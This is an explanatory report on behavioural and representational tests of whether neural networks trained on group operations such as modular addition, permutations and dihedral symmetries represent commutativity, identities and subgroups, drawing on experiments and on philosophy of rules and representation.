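# When does a neural network represent an abstract property? Behavioural and representational tests

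## The question, and the groups and networks used to study it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Suppose researchers train one to add modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of each sum, until it makes no mistakes. It outputs 22 for both 37 + 85 and 85 + 37. Addition is commutative, meaning that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, and the network's outputs are consistent with this for every pair. It is harder to tell whether the network *represents* commutativity, because a printed table of all 10,000 sums is also consistent with it, yet nothing in the table links the entry for 37 + 85 to the entry for 85 + 37.

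Commutativity is an abstract property because it consists of relations among elements and can't be seen in any single element. Asking whether a network represents such a property means asking what it has learned beyond the task itself. Small mathematical tasks suit this question because the experimenter knows every correct answer. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) points out that when a task has only a few hundred possible inputs, one can run the network on all of them instead of sampling. This report returns throughout to a study of such tasks, *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, in which Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups and then looked for traces of properties that were never stated in the training data.

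### Three families of groups

A group is a set together with an operation $*$ that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation must be associative, so that $(a * b) * c = a * (b * c)$. There must be an identity element $e$, with $e * g = g * e = g$ for every $g$, and every element must have an inverse, an element that combines with it to give $e$. The operation does not have to be commutative, meaning that $a * b = b * a$ for all $a$ and $b$.

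Cyclic groups work like addition on a twelve-hour clock, where five hours after nine is two. The group $C_{100}$ consists of the numbers 0 to 99 under addition modulo 100. Its identity is 0, and the inverse of 37 is 63. Every cyclic group is commutative.

The symmetric group $S_n$ contains all the ways of rearranging $n$ objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other, and the order now matters. If three cards are laid out as A B C, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives B C A, but doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B. The identity leaves every object in place. The groups grow quickly with $n$, from 24 elements in $S_4$ to 120 in $S_5$ and 720 in $S_6$.

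The dihedral group $D_n$ contains the turns and flips that fit a regular $n$-sided polygon back into its own outline. There are $n$ turns (including the identity, a turn through zero degrees) and $n$ flips, so $D_{30}$ has 60 elements. $D_n$ is not commutative either. If the top left corner of a square is marked, a quarter turn clockwise followed by a left-right flip returns the mark to the top left, while the flip followed by the turn sends it to the bottom right.

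A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group under the same operation. In $C_6$, the numbers 0 to 5 on a six-hour clock, the set {0, 2, 4} is a subgroup, since adding two even numbers always gives an even number. The set {0, 1, 2} is not, because 1 + 2 = 3 falls outside it. Adding 1 to every member of {0, 2, 4} gives {1, 3, 5}, which is a coset of the subgroup. The cosets of a subgroup, which include the subgroup itself, divide the group into parts of equal size. For example, the subgroup {0, 3} has the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

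The number of subgroups depends on the group. A cyclic group has exactly one subgroup for each divisor of its size, so $C_{100}$ has nine, while $C_{67}$ has only the identity alone and the whole group, because 67 is prime. The best-known subgroup of $S_n$ is the alternating group, which contains the even permutations, those that an even number of swaps can produce. These are half of $S_n$, and the odd permutations form the other coset. Similarly, the rotations of a polygon are half of $D_n$, and the flips form the other coset.

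### What the networks receive as input

A person who adds 37 and 85 can use the structure of the digits, but the networks receive no digits. The usual encoding turns each element of the group into a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for that element, so 37 is no more similar to 38 than to 90. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared the task to a Sudoku, because the network is given part of the operation table and can learn a symbol's properties only from how it combines with other symbols. They noted that, as a result, a network cannot distinguish multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo 97 from adding modulo 96, since the two tasks are the same once the symbols are renamed.

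One of the two kinds of network used is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per group element, and the element with the highest score is the network's answer. The network's internal state at a layer is the vector of values at that layer for one input. The term does not imply that the state represents anything.

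Kvinge and colleagues fed their MLPs two one-hot vectors joined end to end, which makes 200 entries for $C_{100}$. The inputs for 37 + 85 and 85 + 37 have no 1s in the same position, so any connection between the two sums has to come from training.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads a sequence of tokens. It looks up an embedding for each token, a vector learned in training, and adds information about the token's position. Every layer then updates the vector at each position. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a small MLP processes the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, describes the vector at each position as a running sum to which every component adds its output. In the group experiments, the three tokens are the first element, the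 second element and an equals sign. The model computes its answer from the vector at the last position. Because the equals sign is the same for every problem, any information there about the two elements must have arrived through attention.

Kvinge and colleagues note that commutativity is easier for transformers to learn because an element such as 37 has the same embedding whether it comes first or second, apart from the position information. Power and colleagues had found that networks tended to need less training data for commutative operations than for closely related non-commutative ones. They suspected that this was because a transformer can learn a commutative operation by ignoring position.

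Some designs go further and build commutativity into the network. The MLPs in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a study of training dynamics, and in Manir and Rupa's *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) add the two embeddings together before the first layer. Since the sum of two vectors does not depend on their order, such a network gives identical answers to $a * b$ and $b * a$ whatever its weights are, even before training. A test of what a network has *learned* about commutativity therefore needs a design in which the two answers can differ.

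### Memorising first, generalising later

Experimenters divide the full operation table into a training set, which they use to tune the weights, and a held-out test set. A network that has only memorised the training set will do well on it but fail on the test set. On small group tasks, networks sometimes memorise first and generalise later, which Power and colleagues named grokking. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half of the table for training, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 optimisation steps. Test accuracy took nearly a million steps to catch up, with little sign of generalisation in the first 100,000.

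Later experiments reproduced the pattern with shorter delays. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 and saw it generalise after about 10,000 passes through the training data. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) used the same training method for multiplication modulo 113. The network had memorised its training set by pass 500, and its test error fell sharply between passes 9,000 and 14,000.

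The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. Manir and Rupa trained on 20% of the sums modulo 97, and in their standard run the network fitted the training set at step 1,000 and passed 99% on the test set at step 33,000. They chose the small fraction on purpose, because networks trained on larger fractions generalise without the delay. Chance also affects the result, so a finding from a single trained network is weak evidence on tasks like these. Of five runs of the same two-layer design that differed only in their random starting point, three generalised within 34,000 steps, one needed 212,000, and one had still not generalised when the experiment ended at 400,000. Ootani reports from earlier work on tiny transformers that changing only the floating-point environment, the way the hardware rounds numbers, reversed the outcome for 16 to 19% of random seeds,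 though the overall success rate stayed about the same.

Grokking is relevant to the question of representation because one training run produces two networks that both score perfectly on the training set but work differently inside. It also shows that a network's outputs can lag behind changes in its internal mechanism. Nanda and colleagues analysed the inside of their network and found that gradual changes led up to the sudden jump in test accuracy. The network first memorised the training answers, then formed a general mechanism alongside them. Finally, weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero) removed the memorised part. Test accuracy jumped in this last phase, when the general mechanism was already in place, so judging by the test score alone would date the learning too late.

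### The study by Kvinge and colleagues

Kvinge and colleagues, most of them at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, studied groups because they were interested in mathematical discovery. Much work that applies AI to mathematics sets a problem and collects an answer. Research mathematics is more open-ended, and the structures found along the way can matter more than the answer. Kvinge's team therefore asked whether a model trained on a single mathematical task might contain structure that a researcher could extract afterwards. Earlier studies had found sophisticated algebra in networks trained on modular arithmetic and on permutations. Groups offered an elementary test case in which the structure to be found is already known. The team concedes that this avoids the main difficulty of the programme, which is knowing what to look for in an unfamiliar object.

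They trained both MLPs and transformers on fifteen groups:

- the cyclic groups $C_{64}$, $C_{67}$, $C_{100}$, $C_{256}$, $C_{257}$, $C_{508}$ and $C_{512}$;
- the symmetric groups $S_4$, $S_5$ and $S_6$;
- the dihedral groups $D_{30}$, $D_{50}$, $D_{60}$, $D_{120}$ and $D_{240}$.

The operation tables run from 576 entries for $S_4$ to 518,400 for $S_6$. For the results the paper plots, the transformers had four attention blocks, four MLP blocks and internal states of 1,000 numbers per position, and the MLPs had two layers of width 1,000. In each of these cases, 80% of the table was used for training and 20% for testing. This training share is far larger than in the classic grokking experiments, so we should not expect a long delay before the networks generalise. If the split is random, about four in five of the held-out sums of two different numbers also appear in the training set in the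 other order, so a network that exploited commutativity could get them right from memory.

The training examples were labelled only with the correct products, not with whether the operation was commutative, which element was the identity or which elements formed a subgroup. Kvinge and colleagues then applied seven tests: five behavioural tests, which use only the network's outputs, and two representational tests, which use its internal states. The table below gives the paper's summary of the outcomes, with an added column showing each test's type.

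| Property | Test | Looks at | Structure captured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | Symmetric consistency | Outputs | Yes |
| Commutativity | Symmetric consistency with an unseen element | Outputs | Yes |
| Commutativity | Similarity of internal states | Internal states | Yes |
| Identity | Accuracy on problems with the identity | Outputs | No |
| Identity | The same with unseen elements | Outputs | No |
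| Subgroups | Accuracy within the subgroup | Outputs | No |
| Subgroups | Probing for membership | Internal states | Yes |

The one-word verdicts are firmer than the surrounding text. For commutativity, the authors describe "some notion" that "is not robust", and they consider each of the three tests fairly weak evidence on its own. They ran these tests only on cyclic groups, the only commutative family in the study. Results from probing for subgroups varied considerably between runs, and some networks that performed the operation accurately showed almost no evidence of subgroups.

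The two rows for the identity report behavioural tests only. Kvinge and colleagues had no representational test because they could not think of a way to translate "this element is the identity" into a pattern to look for in the networks' internal states. They leave open whether the networks never learned the concept or their own methods were too coarse to detect it.

### Behavioural and representational tests

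The behavioural and representational tests gave opposite results for subgroups. The networks did no better on problems within a subgroup than on problems in general, and improved no sooner, yet their internal states often distinguished pairs of subgroup members from other pairs. Someone who saw only the outputs would have concluded that the networks had learned nothing specific about subgroups.

Outputs can mislead in this way because, as Barez and colleagues put it, two models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one of them general and the other a brittle shortcut. The problem is worst in networks that make no mistakes. All such networks have the same outputs, and so does the printed table, so no behavioural test on ordinary inputs can distinguish them. The tester must instead test the network while it still makes errors, or give it inputs of a kind that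 training left out.

Looking inside a network can reveal structure that its accuracy doesn't suggest. In an early example, Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on $S_5$, using a two-dimensional projection that places similar vectors close together. The 120 permutations formed clusters, and each cluster was a coset of a subgroup.

Internal evidence also has a weakness, because a network may not use the structure found inside it. *Representation biases* (2025) collects several findings in which the arrangement of a system's internal states did not match its computations or its behaviour. If a network's internal states separate subgroup members from other elements, the network contains information about subgroup membership, but it may not use that information to compute the product.

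Behavioural testing involves more than counting correct answers. In *Position*, a paper about AI agents, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue for borrowing the methods of the behavioural sciences, where researchers vary conditions systematically to find out which of several possible strategies produced a given result. They also adopt a warning from the study of animal minds that failing to detect a capacity does not establish its absence. This warning applies to the three rows of the table that read "No".

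Behavioural and representational tests are not perfectly distinct either. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a language model that answered "yes" to every question in a yes-or-no test, so it scored exactly 50% and its answers carried no information. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no", which the model computes just before it picks an answer, ranked the valid cases above the invalid ones fairly well. Reading those scores required no trained probe or access to earlier layers, but a tester who recorded only the chosen answers would have missed the distinction.

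The meaning of a claim about learning depends on the test used to support it. "The network has learned about subgroups" might mean that its accuracy shows a subgroup effect, that an outside observer can read subgroup membership from its internal states, or that the network relies on membership when it computes a product. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between information that is merely present in a system, information in a form the system could use, and information it does use. Researchers have applied the word "representation" to all three.

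## Whether outputs alone could show that a property is represented

If outputs alone could show that a network represents commutativity, nobody would need to look inside it. Long before anyone trained networks on groups, philosophers debated whether two speakers who produce exactly the same sentences could be following different rules, and what would make that true. Their arguments apply to $C_{100}$ with little change. The figures for $C_{100}$ below come from direct calculation, not from that literature.

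### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammar books. The books' rules differ but allow exactly the same sentences, and the pupils end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules *fit* what every pupil says, because fitting requires only that the rules describe it correctly. Each set *guides* only the pupils who learned it, because guiding requires that the rules cause what the pupils say. Both sets also fit what native English speakers say, though neither guides them.

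Quine held that a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows the rule and can state it. The group networks can output only group elements, so by this standard no rule guides them. Quine also discussed an intermediate condition, which he attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers, in which speakers follow rules that they can't state. If that condition exists, two grammars could allow the same sentences and yet only one of them be right for a given speaker.

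Quine allowed that speakers might follow one grammar rather than another that permits the same sentences, but he wanted to know what would count as evidence for this. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence *ABC* into *AB* and *C*, while the other divides it into *A* and *BC*. Asking speakers which division is real doesn't help, because the linguist doesn't yet know what the question means. Quine argued that the evidence had to come from speakers' dispositions to behave in observable ways, and had to go beyond judgements about which sentences are well formed, because the two grammars agree on those. He suggested that speakers might be willing to make or accept certain transformations or inferences and not others.

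Chomsky is generally thought to have answered these criticisms, though King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he did not. Either way, Quine's demand for evidence is reasonable and applies directly to networks. The commutative law fits the outputs of any network that adds correctly. A high rate of agreement between the answers to $a * b$ and $b * a$ shows that the law fits well, but not whether anything in the network causes the agreement.

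### Quus and the unseen cases

Saul Kripke raised a different difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). A person has only ever worked out finitely many sums, and any finite list of answers fits more than one rule. Kripke defined a function called quus, written $\oplus$, as follows:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

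Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their past answers fit quus and addition equally well. If they now answer 125 to 68 + 57, a sceptic can ask what makes this the right way to go on, when quus gives 5.

Kripke rejected the natural reply that the person was disposed all along to answer 125, even though nobody had asked. He objected that dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If the rule someone follows is simply whatever they would answer, a regular mistake becomes the correct application of some other rule.

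In $C_{100}$, a tester can remove the worry about unseen cases by running all 10,000 inputs. A network that trains on 8,000 of the sums has 2,000 left, each with 100 possible answers, so $100^{2000}$, or $10^{4000}$, different functions fit its training data. Only one function fits the outputs for all 10,000 inputs. The problem of mistakes remains. If a network outputs 23 for 37 + 85, then judged by its outputs alone, it is perfectly computing an operation slightly different from addition. The answer is a mistake only by the standard the experimenters set when they labelled the training data.

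### Block's lookup table

Even a complete record of a system's outputs doesn't show how the system produces them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that how it does so can matter a great deal. He was attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block imagined a team of programmers who list every possible conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. When an interrogator types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on until the hour is up. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of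 a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything.

His reason was that the programmers had thought of every clever reply in advance. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability. Similarly, a printed table of sums modulo 100 is perfectly symmetric because whoever filled it in used the correct sums. A network that had only memorised correct answers would be just as consistent on those sums, and its consistency would come from the training labels.

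Block was willing to call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do, even if they processed information quite differently. His argument requires only that one kind of processing not count as intelligent. Because his claim was this modest, he could not say much about the "richness" that his machine lacks. Applied to commutativity, his argument gives us a reason to doubt that correct outputs are sufficient to show that a network represents the property, but no account of what would be sufficient.

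A common reply to Block is that his machine could never exist. There are far too many possible hour-long conversations to store, so anything that converses well must work in some other way. This reply doesn't apply to $C_{100}$, whose operation table has only 10,000 entries. The MLPs in Kvinge and colleagues' plotted results had about 1.3 million weights for a group of this size, or 130 for each entry in the table. Because the task is so small, we can check every output, but a lookup table is also a realistic alternative.

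### Common causes

Gareth Evans's *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) proposed a way to meet Quine's demand. Philosophers call a speaker's knowledge of the rules of a language tacit because speakers can rarely say what they know, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains. Evans wanted to say what makes it true that a speaker tacitly knows one theory of a language rather than another that gives the same results.

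Evans considered a tiny language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald. One theory of this language has 100 axioms, one for the meaning of each sentence. Another has 20 axioms, one for each word, plus a rule for combining them. The 20-axiom theory resembles the theories of meaning that philosophers usually discuss, which Wright (1986) describes in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* as having finitely many axioms for the meanings of the basic expressions. Each sentence has the same meaning under both of Evans's theories.

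Evans suggested that each axiom corresponds to a disposition of the speaker, and that a real state of the speaker underlies each disposition. If a speaker tacitly knows the 20-axiom theory, a single state connected with *a* helps explain why they understand all ten sentences containing *a*. If they tacitly know the 100-axiom theory instead, ten unrelated states help explain this.

The two speakers understand the same sentences today, but they would differ in how they acquire and lose this ability. A speaker with a separate state for each of the 100 sentences has to learn them one at a time, while a speaker with a state for each word can learn *a* and *G* from other sentences and then understand *Ga* on first hearing it. If an injury destroys the second speaker's state for *a*, that speaker stops understanding all ten sentences containing *a*, whereas the first speaker could lose one of them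 and keep the other nine.

Martin Davies developed the idea further in 1987 by making the common cause itself the criterion for tacit knowledge. Wherever a theory derives the meanings of several sentences from the same axiom, the speaker must have a single state that helps explain all the corresponding abilities. On this view, patterns of learning and loss are evidence that such a state exists.

### Four ways to add modulo 100

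We can apply Evans's idea to commutativity by comparing four mechanisms that add modulo 100:

- a full table, with a separate entry for each of the 10,000 ordered sums;
- a half table, which first puts the two numbers in order of size and then looks up the pair, so that 5,050 entries are enough (4,950 pairs of different numbers and 100 doubles such as 37 + 37);
- a counter, which stores only the 100 links from each number to the next (with 0 following 99), starts at the first number and takes as many steps as the second number;
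- a sorting counter, which does the same but always starts at the larger number.

All four give the same answer to each of the 10,000 sums, including 22 for both 37 + 85 and 85 + 37, but they differ in how they would handle learning and damage. The scores on unseen sums in the table below assume that a random 80% of the sums are used for training, that the two tables store only what those sums supply and guess the rest, and that the two counters have learned all their links.

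| Mechanism | Score on the unseen 20% | Damage | Sums lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1% | Delete the entry for 37 + 85 | 1, while 85 + 37 survives |
| Half table | 79% | Delete the entry for 37 and 85 | 2, one in each order |
| Counter | 100% | Delete the link from 50 to 51 | 4,950, including 2,499 that survive in the other order |
| Sorting counter | 100% | Delete the link from 50 to 51 | 2,451, always in both orders |

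The half table scores 79% on unseen sums because it can answer most of them by looking up the same pair in the other order. A network that scored 100% on them could not be working like either table, so that score would be good evidence that it had done more than memorise. However, the score would not distinguish between the two counters.

Damage does distinguish between them. Without the link from 50 to 51, the plain counter gets stuck at 50 when adding 37 + 85. It can still add 85 + 37, because it counts up from 85, wraps from 99 to 0 and stops at 22, before reaching the gap. The plain counter has generalised perfectly, but it uses a separate process for each order, and the two happen to end at the same number. In the sorting counter, one process produces both answers. Whether this amounts to representing commutativity depends on what an internal state must do to count as a representation,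 but it is at least the kind of common cause that Evans and Davies had in mind.

This example matters for trained networks because a network that has learned the general rule for addition may not have learned commutativity, though it is easy to assume it has. Commutativity follows from the rule, but the mechanism that carries out the rule can treat the two orders differently.

### Common causes in neural networks

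The idea is harder to apply to trained networks than to these four mechanisms, because a network computes all its answers with the same weights. In 1990 Davies asked what it would take for a connectionist network, the kind of neural network psychologists use to model the mind, to know a rule. Andrews applies Davies's distinctions to models of reading aloud in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*. In a weak sense, a network knows the rules of spelling if it pronounces invented words correctly, however it does so. In a stricter sense, the components of the input must also play a causal role in determining the output. For example, the network might process the same letter in the same way in every word that contains it.

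A reading network that Seidenberg and McClelland built in 1989 did badly by both standards. It pronounced invented words poorly, and its internal pattern for a word could not be divided into parts that reappeared in other words. Plaut and McClelland's 1993 version pronounced invented words well, which they credited mainly to a change in the architecture. But Andrews points out that they had also changed how the network received words, so that each input unit stood for one letter or letter group in one position. She thinks the new coding could equally well explain the whole improvement.

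The encoding can also mislead us about group networks. Removing an MLP's input unit for 85 in second place would disrupt all 100 sums of the form $a + 85$ but none of the 99 sums that have 85 only in first place. Removing a transformer's single embedding for 85 would disrupt all 199 sums that contain it. This difference comes from the design, so it isn't evidence that the transformer has learned to treat the two orders together. In a transformer trained on $S_5$, where the order matters, removing an element's embedding would also disrupt products with that element in either place.

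Tests for common causes therefore need a comparison. Suppose an experimenter retrains a network to give 23 as the answer to 37 + 85, and its answer to 85 + 37 also changes to 23. This would be weak evidence of a common cause if the answers to many other sums had also gone up by one, and much better evidence if the answers to other sums containing 37 or 85 had stayed the same.

Some connectionists doubted that rules explain what a network does. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard account, due to Paul Smolensky, in which a theory stated in rules describes an idealised subset of a network's behaviour, but knowledge of the rules, even tacit knowledge, does not explain that behaviour. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" account, which posits two systems, or two aspects of one system, only one of which embodies the rules. The network that Nanda and colleagues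 studied came close to fitting the rogue account for part of its training, when its general mechanism coexisted with its memorised answers. Whether knowledge of a rule explains a network's behaviour may therefore depend on the stage of training.

### Replies from the behavioural side

Some philosophers think that a system's behaviour settles what it represents. Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his view, a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably, whatever its internal structure. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he defended this view against the charge that it makes beliefs fictions. He argued that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item.

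By this standard, commutativity is a real pattern in the outputs of all four mechanisms. Listing 10,000 answers, each one of 100 possibilities, takes about 66,000 bits. Using commutativity to leave out duplicates reduces this to about 34,000. The instruction to add the numbers and keep the last two digits is far shorter still. These reductions are the same for the full table and the sorting counter because they depend only on the outputs. An interpretationist (someone who holds a view like Dennett's) can reply that this is the right result and that there is nothing else to find out, but must then accept that commutativity belongs to the printed table as much as to any network.

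The intentional stance probably also has little to offer in such a simple case. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that nearly every theory of belief and desire involves some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They think the crucial issue for language models is whether the outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. A network that only adds modulo 100 gives us no goals to interpret, because we can predict every output by doing the sum ourselves.

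Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief (2002) requires more than correct answers. On this account, to believe something is to match, closely enough, a stereotype made up of dispositions to act, think and have certain experiences. A person who believes that addition is commutative will rearrange a long sum to make it easier, work out 85 + 37 from 37 + 85, and be surprised if the two orders give different totals. A network trained on $C_{100}$ could match at most a small part of this stereotype.

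Schwitzgebel's account allows for in-between cases, where someone has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others. That suits results like those of Kvinge and colleagues, who found a notion of commutativity that was not robust. But the account is about belief, and Schwitzgebel deliberately avoids making belief depend on an internal representation. A network could fall far short of believing that addition is commutative and still have an internal state that represents something about commutativity.

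A defender of the behavioural view could accept everything that Evans said. Learning, forgetting and transferring a skill to new problems are things a system does, and in people we can observe them from outside. Quine asked for dispositions that go beyond the sentences on which two grammars agree, and Evans described some. The defender could conclude that the disagreement was only about how much behaviour to count as evidence.

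This is a good reply, but it stretches the meaning of "behaviour". Block described potential behaviour as what a system would do if its stimuli were different. The four mechanisms respond identically to every possible sum, and deleting a link is not a stimulus. If we count the effects of damage as behaviour, we also have to count the effects of altering a network's internal states, and those experiments are usually taken as the alternative to behavioural testing. The evidence from learning has a different limitation. It depends on how a system acquired its answers, which can't be determined from the answers alone. If a network had learned to add, a printout of all its answers would match it on every sum without having learned anything.

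Patterns of loss can also mislead us. An engineer could rig the full table so that deleting the entry for 37 + 85 also deleted the one for 85 + 37. The two answers would then be lost together, even though no single state had produced both. Conversely, switching off the sorting counter's sorting step would not change its outputs, because counting up from the smaller number also gives the right answer. A tester who tried only this would wrongly conclude that the step did nothing.

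Only a fairly weak version of the behavioural view is therefore defensible. If a network handles the two orders together, this must make some difference to what it would do under some conditions, including learning and damage, since otherwise nothing could count as evidence for it. But a complete record of correct answers could not show whether the network handles them together, because the full table and the sorting counter have the same record.

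In practice, a tester who can see only outputs can get some of the same evidence from the mistakes a network makes while it is still learning. These mistakes may show which answers depend on each other. If the network gets $a + b$ and $b + a$ wrong together much more often than its overall error rate would predict, the two answers probably share a cause, though that cause may lie in the network's design rather than in anything it has learned.

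## What an internal state must do to count as a representation

Suppose a tester finds an internal state that helps produce the answers to both 37 + 85 and 85 + 37. The two answers then have a common cause, as Evans and Davies required, but that cause need not represent anything. A flat battery, for example, can make two lamps fail together without representing either of them.

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that represents, from its content, what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introduction to these ideas for AI researchers, notes that researchers often blur the two by using "feature" both for a curve in a picture and for the part of a network that detects curves. In a group network, the vehicle would be an internal state, and the content might be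 that both numbers are even. Researchers can measure the vehicles exactly, so the hard part is deciding what content, if any, they have. Most of the accounts below concern brains or language models. The applications to groups, including their figures, are direct calculations unless a source is named.

### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding turns three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse into tests. The tests apply to a system that performs a task on a set of inputs. Its earlier layers turn each input $s$ into a vector of activations $h(s)$, and its later layers turn that vector into an output. Each input also has a true label for some property $Z$. The three conditions specify what it takes for the activations, considered across all the inputs, to represent $Z$.

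**Information.** The activations must carry information about $Z$. Harding measures this by mutual information:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty afterwards. For example, the even numbers in $C_{100}$ form a subgroup of 50 elements. Let $Z$ be whether both numbers in a sum are even. This is true of a quarter of the 10,000 sums, so $H(Z)$ is 0.81 bits. A state that determines $Z$ carries all 0.81 bits, while one that encodes only the answer carries 0.31 bits, because an odd answer rules out two even numbers but an even answer could also come from two odd ones.

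Mutual information is hard to calculate for large vectors, so Harding uses probes, which are classifiers trained to predict the property $Z$ from the activations. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so if the loss is well below $H(Z)$, the activations carry information about $Z$.

**Use.** The system must use this information to perform its task. Harding tests this with an intervention called *ablate*, which alters $h(s)$ so that every suitable probe for $Z$ becomes less certain, while probes for other properties barely change their predictions. If the output then gets worse in an expected way, the system was using the information. For example, a language model that continues "the man with the children" might give "is" 99% probability and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using it. If the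 model instead switches to "was" and "were" in the old proportions, its performance may also get worse, but this is no evidence that it was using grammatical number.

**Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for a state to represent $Z$ wrongly. To test this, the tester takes an input that the network gets wrong, shifts $h(s)$ so that the probes' predictions move towards the true label, again leaving other properties alone, and checks whether the output improves. Suppose a network trained on $C_{100}$ answers 21 to 36 + 84, and the probes classify its state as one in which the numbers are not both even. If correcting the state changes the answer to 20, the state had misrepresented the two numbers. If the answer remains 21, the error probably came from elsewhere.

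Misrepresenting a property $Z$ is different from not representing it at all. A state can misrepresent $Z$ only if the activations generally carry information about $Z$ and this particular state causes the later layers to process the input as if it had the wrong label.

Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. The tests are also ideals that experiments can only approximate, because nobody can train every suitable probe or check that an intervention has left every other property alone. One vector carries information about many properties, so an intervention on one property may well disturb another. The evidence for a representation therefore comes in degrees, depending on how closely the experiments approximate the tests.

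### Information, usable format and actual use

Baker and colleagues discuss many of the same conditions but assign them to different concepts of representation, arranged in three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Level 2 requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, or to be in a format the system could use. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes elaborate further processing. Researchers usually count information as usable if a linear classifier can decode it. At Level 3, the state must play a causal role in what the system does.

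The levels are not ranked, partly because they are not nested. A Level 2 representation need not carry information about the current state of the world, as when activity in a mouse's brain traces a path the mouse has never taken through a maze. A Level 3 study can establish that a state is used without identifying its content. For example, neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and triggers the strike at prey, but they still disagree about whether it represents food or small moving objects.

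Each level also leaves something out. Level 1 doesn't account for error. For example, someone wearing glasses that flip the image will reach in the wrong direction, although their visual system carries as much information as before. Meeting Level 2 doesn't show that a system uses the information it contains. Level 3 excludes states that will matter only later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone has learned by sound but doesn't yet understand.

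Whether a given group network represents subgroup membership depends on the level applied. At Level 1, an MLP's input already represents subgroup membership before any weights have acted on it, and the later layers can only preserve or lose that information. At Level 2, the later layers can make the information easier to read by rearranging it. At Level 3, the test is whether altering the information would alter the product.

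The level that matters depends on who is supposed to use the representation. For the kind of mathematical discovery that Kvinge's team had in mind, the user is a researcher, so Level 2 is enough, but it doesn't support the further claim that the network itself relies on subgroups. Baker and colleagues warn that a new user can change what a state represents. For example, a security system might use someone's brain activity as a login signature, whatever that activity represents in the brain.

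### The problem of content

A state that carries information about one property usually carries information about several. Jerry Fodor showed in 1987 that this makes it hard to say what the state represents, a difficulty philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in someone's brain becomes active when they see a horse and when they see a cow on a dark night. We want to say that they mistook the cow for a horse, but the state correlates better with "horse, or cow at night" than with "horse". If the longer phrase gives the state's content, the person made no mistake.

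The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* explains how misrepresentation can mislead researchers who study the insides of networks. To find a network's representation of horses, they often look for a state that is active if and only if a horse is present. A state that does represent horses will fail this test whenever the network makes a mistake, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the state has several meanings.

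A similar difficulty arises in $D_{30}$, where Kvinge and colleagues trained probes to pick out pairs of elements that are both turns. Any two turns commute. Of the 3,600 ordered pairs in $D_{30}$, 900 consist of two turns, and only 180 others commute (a flip commutes with the identity, the half-turn, itself and the flip at right angles to it). The labels "both are turns" and "these two commute" agree on the other 95% of pairs. If a probe separates pairs of turns from the rest fairly well, the states it reads might stand for either property. A high overall score can't distinguish the two, though the probe's results on the 180 exceptions could help.

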